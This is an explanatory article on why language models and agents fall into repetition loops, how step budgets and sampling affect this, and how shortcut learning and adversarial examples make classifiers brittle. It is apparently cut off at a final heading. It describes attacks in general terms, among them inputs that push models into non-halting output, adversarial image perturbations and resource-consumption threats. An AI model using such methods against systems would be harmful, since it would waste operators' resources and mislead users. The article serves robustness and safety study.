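# Can AI systems be trapped in loops, and does strong pattern learning make them brittle?

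## What it means for an AI system to be stuck or brittle

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today get their abilities from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. Two criticisms of such systems are often made together. The first is that they can get trapped in repetition, as when a chatbot writes the same sentence over and over or a software assistant endlessly retries the same failed step, and that someone can trigger this at will with a suitable input. The second is that becoming very good at the patterns in its examples makes a system fragile, so that it breaks when a case departs from those patterns even slightly. Combined, they amount to the claim that a system's skill with patterns can be used to paralyse it. But either criticism could be true without the other, since a system could loop for reasons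 unrelated to fragility, and a fragile system may give wrong answers without ever looping.

### How a language model writes and stops

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's earlier output, including any mistakes and repetitions, therefore becomes part of its next input. The run ends when the software picks a special stop token or when the run reaches its step budget, a limit on tokens, steps, time or money that the operator sets outside the model. The model assigns the stop token a probability as it does any other token, so if that probability never gets high enough, only the budget ends the run.

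Whether a model gets stuck in a loop depends a lot on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same text always leads to the same continuation. Sampling picks tokens at random, and a token to which the model gives the raw score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the probabilities the model learned, and lower temperatures favour the leading token. Suppose that during a proof the model gives 0.6 to restating a known fact and 0.4 to taking the next step. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0, which is greedy decoding, they become 1 and 0. If the same choice keeps coming back with the same probabilities, greedy decoding restates the fact every time, while sampling at T = 1 has more than a 90% chance of taking the step within five rounds. *Wait, Wait,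 Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In that chain, the model can try an approach, check it and go back. Going back is a normal part of such text, and Pipis and colleagues think this makes loops more likely.

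An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a command line. It is designed to run in a loop, calling a tool, receiving the result and producing the next action until its output marks the task as done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats this loop as dangerous when it has no effective limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout. OpenAI's software kit for building agents, for instance, lets developers set a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it.

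### Four outcomes that people confuse

A user who waits in vain for an answer will call the system stuck, a word that covers several different events. In a loop, the system repeats itself without progress and would continue until something outside it ended the run. Over-generation is output far longer than the task needs, and it may well end on its own, even with the right answer. In a freeze, the system takes no action, as when a vehicle stands still at a junction or a program waits for a reply that never arrives. A wrong answer given quickly is also a failure, and often the worst of the four for the user, because its timing gives no sign that it is wrong.

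Long but useful reasoning is hard to distinguish from a loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the output of reasoning models into four states. The first is direct answering. In the second, effective reflection, the model makes a bounded series of corrections that contributes to the answer. In the third, excessive reflection, it keeps revisiting similar issues after useful progress has stopped. The fourth, persistent looping, requires identical content, no substantive progress and no natural end within the available budget. The budget condition makes looping observable, but a run cut off at its limit might still have ended on its own if it had been allowed to continue.

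Only one of the four outcomes, the freeze, is paralysis in the ordinary sense. A looping reasoning model keeps working at full speed, and every token it generates adds to the bill, so it is more like an infinite loop in a program. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a software deadlock, which is misleading on this point because in a deadlock two programs each wait for the other and neither does any work.

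Failing to finish is also different from giving up. In the agent tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model tended to abandon hard tasks, while another tended to reuse a plan that had already failed. In one run, the second model wrote "I am giving up" at turn 71 and later produced an identical turn, with the run still open.

### Verbatim, semantic and action loops

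In a verbatim loop, a model repeats the same text over and over. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker-3 1.5B a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. This small reasoning model was made by distillation, meaning it was trained on the outputs of a larger model. Under greedy decoding, it eventually began repeating one statement, that the word is the sorted pair, and never moved on.

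In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same idea or step in different words. Earlier in the same run, the model had derived several times that each word is a pair in alphabetical order. On another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again. Duan and colleagues found that this kind of semantic repetition comes before verbatim repetition in reasoning models. They also distinguish loops of statements from loops of digits. Repeated digits can be correct, though, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7, which repeats 142857 forever.

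In an action loop, an agent or vehicle repeats the same actions without making progress, like a robotaxi that keeps circling one car park. *DeLoop* (2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time.

Repeating an action is often sensible, such as pressing "next page" ten times to read a long document. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts an action as repeated only if the state of the task is also the same as before. Action loops can also be temporary. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), agents working on a mechanical puzzle with movable joints eventually broke out of their loops, but they had often used so many moves by then that they reached the move limit before solving the puzzle.

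Researchers draw the line for counting a loop in very different places:

| Work | What repeats | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | A run of 30 consecutive units of text | At 20 appearances in one response |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | A tool call with identical arguments | After three consecutive turns |
| *DeLoop* | A tool call with identical arguments and the same result | At the second occurrence anywhere in the run |
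| *Stop Going in Circles* | An action in the same state | When the model proposes it after two executions |
| *Probing an Embodied LLM* | A sequence of three or more actions | At the second occurrence in one trial |

Loop rates from these works are not comparable with one another. *DeLoop* counts a whole run as looping if it contains a single wasted search, even if the agent then completes its task. It also counts a run in which the agent checks five times whether a download has finished and gets "not yet" each time, although the agent is only waiting. The threshold used by Pipis and colleagues, by contrast, picks out runs that have collapsed into copying and can miss a semantic loop, whose wording changes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* tries to catch stalled reasoning by measuring the overlap in wording between consecutive steps, with a threshold of 75%,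 but this would also miss a failed plan repeated in new words.

### Brittleness and shortcuts

Brittleness is a large drop in performance after a small or irrelevant change in the input. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show how it can arise in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing when the researchers removed the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape.

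Position was a shortcut here, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. The rearranged pictures are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on, which can occur without an attacker. An adversarial input is one that somebody builds to make the system fail. A person who had worked out the network's rule could place a moon at the top right and expect the network to call it a star. Real attacks can be much subtler, and Geirhos and colleagues mention changes to photographs that are too slight for people to see but completely disrupt a network's predictions.

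The example shows that a network can score highly on familiar material after learning the wrong rule, but it does not show that strong pattern learning causes brittleness. The network learned its pattern thoroughly, but at least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well. It could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the researchers had in mind, so a better learner would have faced the same ambiguity. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Larger data sets may not solve the problem, because Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large collections of real-world data usually contain numerous shortcuts.

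Animals use shortcuts too. The same researchers describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart but turned out to be smelling the paint. The story is based on a colleague's recollection.

### Older versions of the idea

Fiction described machines stuck in loops well before researchers could study real ones. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. Its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, and the order was not emphatic, so at a certain distance from the pool its drives to obey and to protect itself balance, and it runs around the pool in a huge circle. Calling it back does not work. The loop ends when a man puts his own life in danger, because the robot's rule to protect humans outranks both drives.

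The better-known device is the paradox. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), an insoluble conflict leaves a robot catatonic, and in the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), the sentence "I am lying" burns out an android's mind. In Gordon R. Dickson's "Monkey Wrench" (1951), a man bets that he can break the computer of a weather station on Venus. He tells it to reject what he is saying because all his statements are incorrect. The puzzle ties up every circuit, including those that keep the station habitable, which dooms him and his host. In Schlock Value's blog review of the story, *Monkey Wrench* (2019), the reviewer says that today he would end the hung process or restart the machine. The fictional computer has no step budget. It also has to settle whether a statement is true before it can do anything else, whereas a language model can produce a next token after a paradox as after any other sentence.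 Whether paradoxes still set off loops has to be tested, and Duan and colleagues include them among the seven kinds of task in their looping benchmark.

Philosophers' favourite example of an animal that seems both stuck and brittle is the digger wasp *Sphex*, because a trivial disturbance appears to make her repeat herself endlessly. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again, supposedly every time the cricket is moved. One experimenter moved it forty times. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks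 intelligent but is merely mechanical.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a related wasp abandon the routine after four to seven rounds. Wooldridge probably took the story from a book that described their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but he left theirs out. In the most careful test Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

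Many wasps did loop for as long as the test lasted, so these figures do not make the story false. But later writers had little evidence for the general rule they drew from it, that *Sphex* cannot do otherwise. The repetition may even be useful, because some wasps turn around inside the burrow to get into position to pull in their prey. Anyone who sees one chatbot repeat itself and concludes that all learning systems must do so is also generalizing from too little evidence.

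### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal result covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Its usefulness depends on whether real systems meet those assumptions. A proof about greedy decoding does not apply to sampling without further argument, and a proof about unlimited running time may matter little for a system with a step limit.

Controlled experiments can establish causes. If researchers change only the temperature and the number of loops falls, the change in temperature caused the drop, at least for those models and prompts. Some researchers build an artificial task in which they know exactly which moves make progress. Pipis and colleagues do this with paths through a small graph, and they warn that the task does not capture the full complexity of real reasoning models. Studies of a model's internals can show which parts are active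 while it repeats itself. To find out whether the loop depends on those parts, researchers have to alter them and see whether the repetition stops.

Successful attack experiments prove that someone with a given kind of access to the model can make it fail. They do not measure how often ordinary users will encounter that failure. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a cleverer one may succeed. Altered tests, in which researchers change the names, numbers or setting of a familiar problem, can show whether a model is using a general method or a memorised pattern, but only if the new version is no harder than the old one. Otherwise, a drop in score may be due to the added difficulty.

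Reports from deployed systems show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and how it affects the people nearby. They seldom include the number of successful runs, so they can rarely be used to calculate a failure rate, and companies often keep the cause private. Tests of fixes can support an explanation of why loops occur if a fix aimed at the supposed cause works better than one that is not. A limit on the number of steps cannot provide that support because it ends every loop, whatever the cause. It also ends some runs that were about to reach the right answer.

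## What theory says about when a text generator must loop

A generator that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and can distinguish only finitely many situations, must either stop or repeat itself forever. However well it has learned, if it doesn't stop, it will eventually return to an earlier situation and make the same choices again. Language models in use meet these conditions only in part, and most choose tokens with some randomness, so a theory of looping also has to explain how likely a loop is and how long it lasts.

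### Why a deterministic generator stops or cycles

A generator that uses greedy decoding and conditions only on the last k tokens of its text must eventually stop or loop. If its vocabulary has V tokens, excluding the stop token, those k tokens can form at most V^k different sequences, or states. Each state determines the next token, and therefore the next state. A run that has written V^k tokens without stopping has passed through V^k + 1 states, including the starting one, so at least one state has occurred twice. The generator then repeats the text it wrote between those two occurrences forever.

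With V = 2 and k = 2, the tokens are A and B and the four states are AA, AB, BA and BB. Suppose the generator writes B after AA, B after AB, A after BB and A after BA. Starting from AA, it writes B, B, A, A and returns to AA, so the text repeats AABB forever. If it writes B after BA instead, it never returns to AA and repeats ABB. If it stops after BA, the text ends at AABBA. With only four states, the generator must eventually stop or cycle, but which it does depends on the rule. Each state can lead to A, B or a stop, so there are 81 possible rules. Starting from AA, 43 of them stop and 38 cycle.

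Counting states does not predict an early loop either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 128,000 allow 10^640,000 states, so a run could last longer than anyone could wait before repeating one. The loops that researchers observe begin within thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, so something other than a shortage of states must cause them.

### Loops as fixed points

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) use this idea to describe output that never ends in *Non-Halting Queries*. For a loop of c tokens, they treat c steps of the model as a single function that maps a full context to the context c tokens later. In the small example, three steps lead from AB to BB, then BA, then back to AB, so AB is a fixed point of the three-step function. A model is stuck when its context contains only copies of the loop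 and every next token continues the pattern.

Their theorem turns this into a test. Suppose the model writes b tokens before entering a loop of c tokens, and its context holds w tokens. At temperature 0, the model never halts if the loop is still running when the output reaches b + c + w tokens, and every endless loop passes this test. By token b + w, the prompt and the opening have dropped out of the context. Until then, something in them could still make the model stop. The next c tokens after b + w go through the loop once. After that, every context repeats an earlier one, so the model continues it in the same way.

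The theorem assumes that the model sees exactly the last w tokens and chooses the next one without randomness. It also applies only to a loop that already exists. Hammouri and colleagues offer a looser argument for why such loops should exist. There are far more possible token sequences than any training set contains, so some repeating sequences resemble nothing the model has learned from, and a slight tendency to copy the pattern in the prompt may then determine the next token. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Even if a fixed point exists, an ordinary prompt may not lead to it, because developers train chat models to end their answers.

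The test is also hard to apply to commercial models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers sent into loops, had a context of 128,000 tokens, but the service cut off every answer at 4,096. The recorded reason for ending the answer was length, so the model had not chosen the stop token by then, but it is unknown whether it ever would have.

### Where real systems depart from the argument

In practice, a context usually starts short and grows with each new token until it is full. No state can occur twice during that time, so a model could in principle count the copies of a sentence and stop at the thousandth. If the service ends the run when the context is full, the counting argument never applies.

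Other systems continue by dropping part of the context. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that keep the first few tokens and a recent stretch, and others that keep the tokens that have received the most attention from the model. These methods work on a cache of intermediate results computed for earlier tokens. Cached results can carry traces of text that has since been dropped, so the last k tokens alone no longer determine the next one. The computer's memory is still finite, so a deterministic system must eventually stop or cycle, but it can have far more than V^k states.

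A loop can become stable long before a state repeats exactly. Many models encode position as the distance between tokens. When the text repeats with a short period, each new token has nearly the same neighbours at the same distances as the matching token one period earlier. Xu and colleagues show that the model's attention scores are then approximately the same too. Their derivation assumes the model is already repeating, so it helps explain why loops last but not why they begin.

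Greedy decoding is not perfectly deterministic in practice. When Pipis and colleagues used it to have a model continue the same text five times, they got two different continuations.

### What chance changes

A model that samples its output can leave a loop at any token. Suppose each pass through a loop leads to another with fixed probability q. The chance of at least m passes is q^(m−1), and summing over m gives an expected 1/(1−q) passes, which is 10 for q = 0.9 and 1,000 for q = 0.999. Both loops are certain to end eventually, but the second may well last until generation is cut off. Pipis and colleagues set a 30,000-token limit for their reasoning models, which is enough for 1,000 passes through a 30-token sentence. With q = 0.999, about 37% of loops would still be going at that point.

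The result can change if repetition makes further repetition more likely. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop on pass n is 1/n², starting from n = 2. The chance of still being in the loop after pass N is the product of the factors 1 − 1/n², each of which equals (n−1)(n+1)/n². Most terms cancel, leaving (N+1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. Half of all runs therefore never leave, even though the chance of leaving is never zero. By pass 10, 45% of runs have left, and only another 5% ever will.

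| Chance of leaving on each pass | Chance of ever leaving | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/n, from the second pass | 1 | Infinite |
| 1/n², from the second pass | 1/2 | Infinite |

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that a generator is certain to end only if its chances of producing the stop token, added up over all steps, grow without limit, or if one of them equals 1. In one of their examples, the chance of stopping is always above zero but shrinks exponentially, and the generator ends with a probability of only about 0.70. An event is certain to happen eventually if its probability at each step stays above some fixed positive value, but this can fail if the probability keeps shrinking. Hammouri and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that any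 event with a probability above zero becomes certain in the long run.

Such a floor exists for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Du and colleagues prove that text from a transformer with a fixed number of layers always ends if the software samples from all tokens. The numbers inside the network stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the probability of the stop token cannot approach zero. But the floor may be so low that no user could tell the result from an endless loop. For example, if the chance of leaving a loop on pass n falls as 1/n² until it reaches one in a million at pass 1,000, about half of the runs are still looping at that point, and they need another million passes on average.

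Many services do not sample from all tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to more than p. Hammouri and colleagues give 0.8 to 1 as the typical range for p. If p is 0.95 and every token in a loop has a probability of 0.96, the software discards every alternative, and the generator can't leave the loop, just as under greedy decoding. If it sampled from all tokens, it would leave the loop after 25 tokens on average.

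Discarding unlikely tokens can also remove the stop token. Suppose a model always gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and the stop token 0.1. Full sampling ends the text after ten steps on average, but top-p sampling with p = 0.8 keeps only A and B, so the text never ends. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that greedy decoding, top-p sampling and other common methods can all run forever on a model that is certain to stop under full sampling.

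### Why repetition can feed itself

There is evidence that q rises during a loop. Pipis and colleagues observed that a model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal when a loop starts and become increasingly concentrated as the text repeats. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study with a similar finding.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few highly repetitive texts in the training data could cause this. For example, suppose one training text in 1,000 repeats a sentence forever, while in the others each sentence repeats the previous one with probability 0.3. The chance of a repetition is about 0.30 at the start of a text. After five repetitions, the text is much more likely than at the start to be one of the endless ones, and the chance of another repetition is about 0.50. After ten, it is 0.996.

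A model that learned these texts perfectly would show the same rise, so growing confidence in a loop is not by itself a sign of bad learning. But such a model would loop forever in only one text in 1,000. If a model loops much more often than its training texts do, the cause must be the way the software picks tokens or an error in learning.

### Repetition as a Markov chain

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, look for the cause of repetition in language itself. They start from a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The stop token is an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. Under greedy decoding, every word has exactly one successor, so a sentence that contained the word "the" twice would never end.

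With sampling, a chain of this kind can still have traps. In an example from Du and colleagues, the word a leads to itself with probability 0.7, to b with 0.2 and to the stop token with 0.1, while b leads only to b. The text ends with probability 1/3 and otherwise reaches b and stays there. A chain with finitely many states is certain to end only if every state it can reach has a path to the stop token. A chain built by counting which words follow which in a collection of finished texts always meets this condition, because each word lies on a path to the end of some text. Under full sampling, such a chain may repeat itself for a while but cannot get trapped.

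To measure repetition short of a permanent trap, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability,

R = Σ trace(B^(2m)) / s^m, summed over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here B is the table of probabilities for moving from one ordinary word to another, and s is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace of B^(2m) adds up each word's chance of returning to itself after 2m steps, including by going around an m-step loop twice. Dividing by s^m adjusts for the number of paths the text could take.

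Fu and colleagues then derive upper limits on R. The limits rise when the probabilities in the table are more uneven and fall when the stop token is more probable. They can also become very large when some words have high inflow, meaning that many other words lead to them with high probability. A frequent word does not necessarily have high inflow, and in this account inflow draws the text back to the same place. When the researchers merged pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, 29% of a language model's output lay in repeated snippets, compared with 32% to 41% with temperature, top-p and similar sampling methods alone.

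Fu and colleagues conclude that language itself causes repetition, but their mathematics does not establish this, because a higher upper limit on R does not necessarily mean a higher R. Their extension to models that read more than one word assumes that context changes the table only by small, independent random amounts that average out to zero. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the typical change must be below 0.01. This assumption fails when a loop reinforces itself, because context can then push one probability close to 1 and keep it there.

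### How a failure to learn can favour repetition

In Proposition 3.1, Pipis and colleagues instead attribute looping to learning. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In situation i, the next step in the training texts is the correct step a_i with probability 1−p and an easy repetitive step a_0, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them, assigning x_0 to the easy step and x_1 to x_n to the hard steps a_1 to a_n.

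Training minimises the average loss

−p log x_0 − ((1−p)/n)(log x_1 + … + log x_n),

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another must bring no gain, so the ratios p/x_0 and (1−p)/(n·x_i) must all equal the same number. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that number is 1. The learner therefore gives p to the easy step and (1−p)/n to each hard one. These are simply the frequencies of the steps across all situations taken together.

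With p = 0.3, the training texts take the correct step 70% of the time, so a perfect learner under greedy decoding would always take it. The confused learner also gives the repetitive step its correct probability of 0.3, but it splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among the n hard steps it cannot tell apart. When n = 2, each hard step gets 0.35, which still beats 0.3. When n = 3, each gets 0.23, so greedy decoding picks the repetitive step, as it does for every larger n. Sampling at temperature 1 would pick the repetitive step 30% of the time, but at n = 5 it would pick the correct step only 14% of the time.

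A preference for an easy step causes a loop only if that step leads back to the same decision with roughly the same probabilities. If earlier visits change those probabilities, the model could choose a different step the next time, which is one reason Pipis and colleagues then tested the idea on trained transformers.

They also apply the proposition to language models by treating a step as a short stretch of tokens. The argument holds for the probability of a whole stretch, but greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If all five hard steps began with "Therefore", that word would have their combined probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it over the repetition. The model would then move on, perhaps in a wrong direction. The mechanism is strongest when the hard steps begin with different tokens.

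On this account, a model loops because it has failed to learn a distinction. A better learner would loop less, which counts against the idea that skill with patterns causes loops.

### Why the halting problem does not rule out a defence

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that ran the test on itself and then did the opposite, making the result wrong. The proof does not rule out protecting a system against endless loops.

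Turing's result, however, concerns programs with unlimited memory. A greedy generator with a fixed context has finitely many states, so running it for long enough will show whether it stops or loops. If it repeats a state, it will loop forever. An agent with a command line is a harder case because it can write and run its own programs, and a perfect test of whether the agent will finish would have to cover those programs too. But the proof rules out only a test that is right in every case, and a loop detector can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

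A step budget requires no prediction, and the model's text cannot change it because the budget sits outside the model. For example, Xu and colleagues ended every run in their experiments at 2,500 tokens.

The budget also ends some runs that would have finished. Suppose that 50 runs in 1,000 are stuck forever and that 19 of the other 950 need more than 20,000 tokens. A budget of 20,000 tokens ends all 69, and 28% of them would have finished. Doubling the budget may save some of those 19, but it also doubles the number of tokens each stuck run uses.

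The budget has to cover everything the system starts. A limit on the length of each answer does not stop an agent from requesting more answers indefinitely. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also warn of agents that start background processes with no clear end, and a limit on the agent's own turns would not stop those processes.

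## What theory says about accuracy and robustness

The idea that skill with patterns makes a system fragile can be stated precisely for classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker may change each input in the most harmful way within a fixed limit, for example by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in every pixel. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can also leave an input unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether, beyond some point, raising standard accuracy must lower robust accuracy.

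### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability and consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number, the strong feature, equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d numbers, the weak features, each come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η for class +1 and on −η for class −1, where η is small.

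Suppose that d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so training for accuracy alone favours the weak features. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.06, which is 2η, can move the centre of the average for class +1 from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign under this attack because a change of 0.06 cannot make +1 negative.

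The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attacker who can change each number by 2η or more is at most

pδ/(1 − p),

provided that p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the task itself.

In the proof, the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. An attacked input from class +1 with a correct strong feature therefore looks the same as an untouched input from class −1 with an incorrect one. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

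With p = 0.95, the strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of untouched inputs, while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker then makes the weak features point to the wrong class in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a fifth of these new conflicts, it gets 19% of all inputs right. In the other 5%, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class. A classifier whose 1% of errors were all on conflicts follows the features when they agree, so it gets these inputs wrong. The formula gives the same limit, 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.19.

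At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone. The limit falls to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to zero at 100%. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a simple linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training leads to more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which uses inputs already altered by an attack, leads the classifier to rely on the strong feature and gives it an accuracy of p on both measures.

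Whether this limit applies to real tasks depends on whether they resemble this one. The limit disappears if some reliable feature is enough to classify every case correctly, or if the attacker is too weak to disguise one class as the other.

In tests on pictures, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network from Tsipras and colleagues got 92.2% of test pictures right, but none under an attack of 8 brightness steps. With adversarial training, it got 79.6% right without the attack and 41.9% under it. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% and left standard accuracy at about 99.3%. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and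 colleagues, 2019) reports that standard accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.5% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

The robust accuracy figures are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that calculating a network's exact robust accuracy is generally intractable.

### Two ways to fail under attack

A classifier may be wrong about an input before anyone touches it. Or it may be right, but with the input so close to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, that an attacker can push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express this as

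robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network above has a natural error of 7.8% and a boundary error of 92.2%. The adversarially trained network has a natural error of 20.4% and a boundary error of 37.6%, so the training added about 13 points of natural error and removed about 55 points of boundary error.

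The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, because both terms could be zero. The same work uses a toy example to show that they can conflict. Points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips that alternate between the negative and the positive class. Each strip is as wide as the farthest distance an attacker can move a point. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a strip of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

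This example assumes an attacker strong enough to move points into the region that really belongs to the other class. The perfect classifier labels the moved point correctly, but the definition counts this as an error because the definition keeps the point's old label. With photographs, the equivalent would be changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, whereas the usual attacks make changes that people barely notice.

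The equation also led to a training method called TRADES. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the classifier's answer to an input differs from its answer to the attacked version. The developer chooses the penalty's weight. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, while the earlier defences in the comparison reached at most about 47%.

### Patterns that work but that people cannot see

The weak features in the first task are made up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain similar features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class, and non-robust if a small attack can destroy or reverse that correlation.

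They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they chose a target class for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. The permitted change, if spread evenly over the picture, would be about two brightness steps per colour value. They labelled each altered picture with its target class, so a picture that people would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

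In one version, the researchers chose the target class at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every normal picture wrong. They repeated both versions with photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
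|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something in the tiny alterations that also appears in normal pictures and helps classify them. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the CIFAR-10 scores fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. With these alterations, the new network in the fixed-target version mostly learned to match the visible content with its wrong labels.

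In a companion experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features instead. They built training pictures that kept only what an adversarially trained network responded to, then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of normal pictures correctly, and 48.2% under a small attack. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the training data made the network much more robust, but lowered its standard accuracy by about ten points.

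These results support the view that strong pattern learning can produce brittleness. The patterns help with new pictures from the same source, so they are not accidents of the training set. The position shortcut in the example of stars and moons, by contrast, stopped working as soon as the arrangement changed. A network that learns these patterns performs its assigned task well, and ordinary training does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

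But the experiment shows only that non-robust features are sufficient for good accuracy, not that they are necessary. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. They also concede that a little visible information leaks into the random-target pictures, and that attacks can exploit other weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, which is the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If that overlap were the main cause, the fragility would come from how networks store patterns, and changing the patterns in the data might not fix it.

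### Is there room for a classifier that has both?

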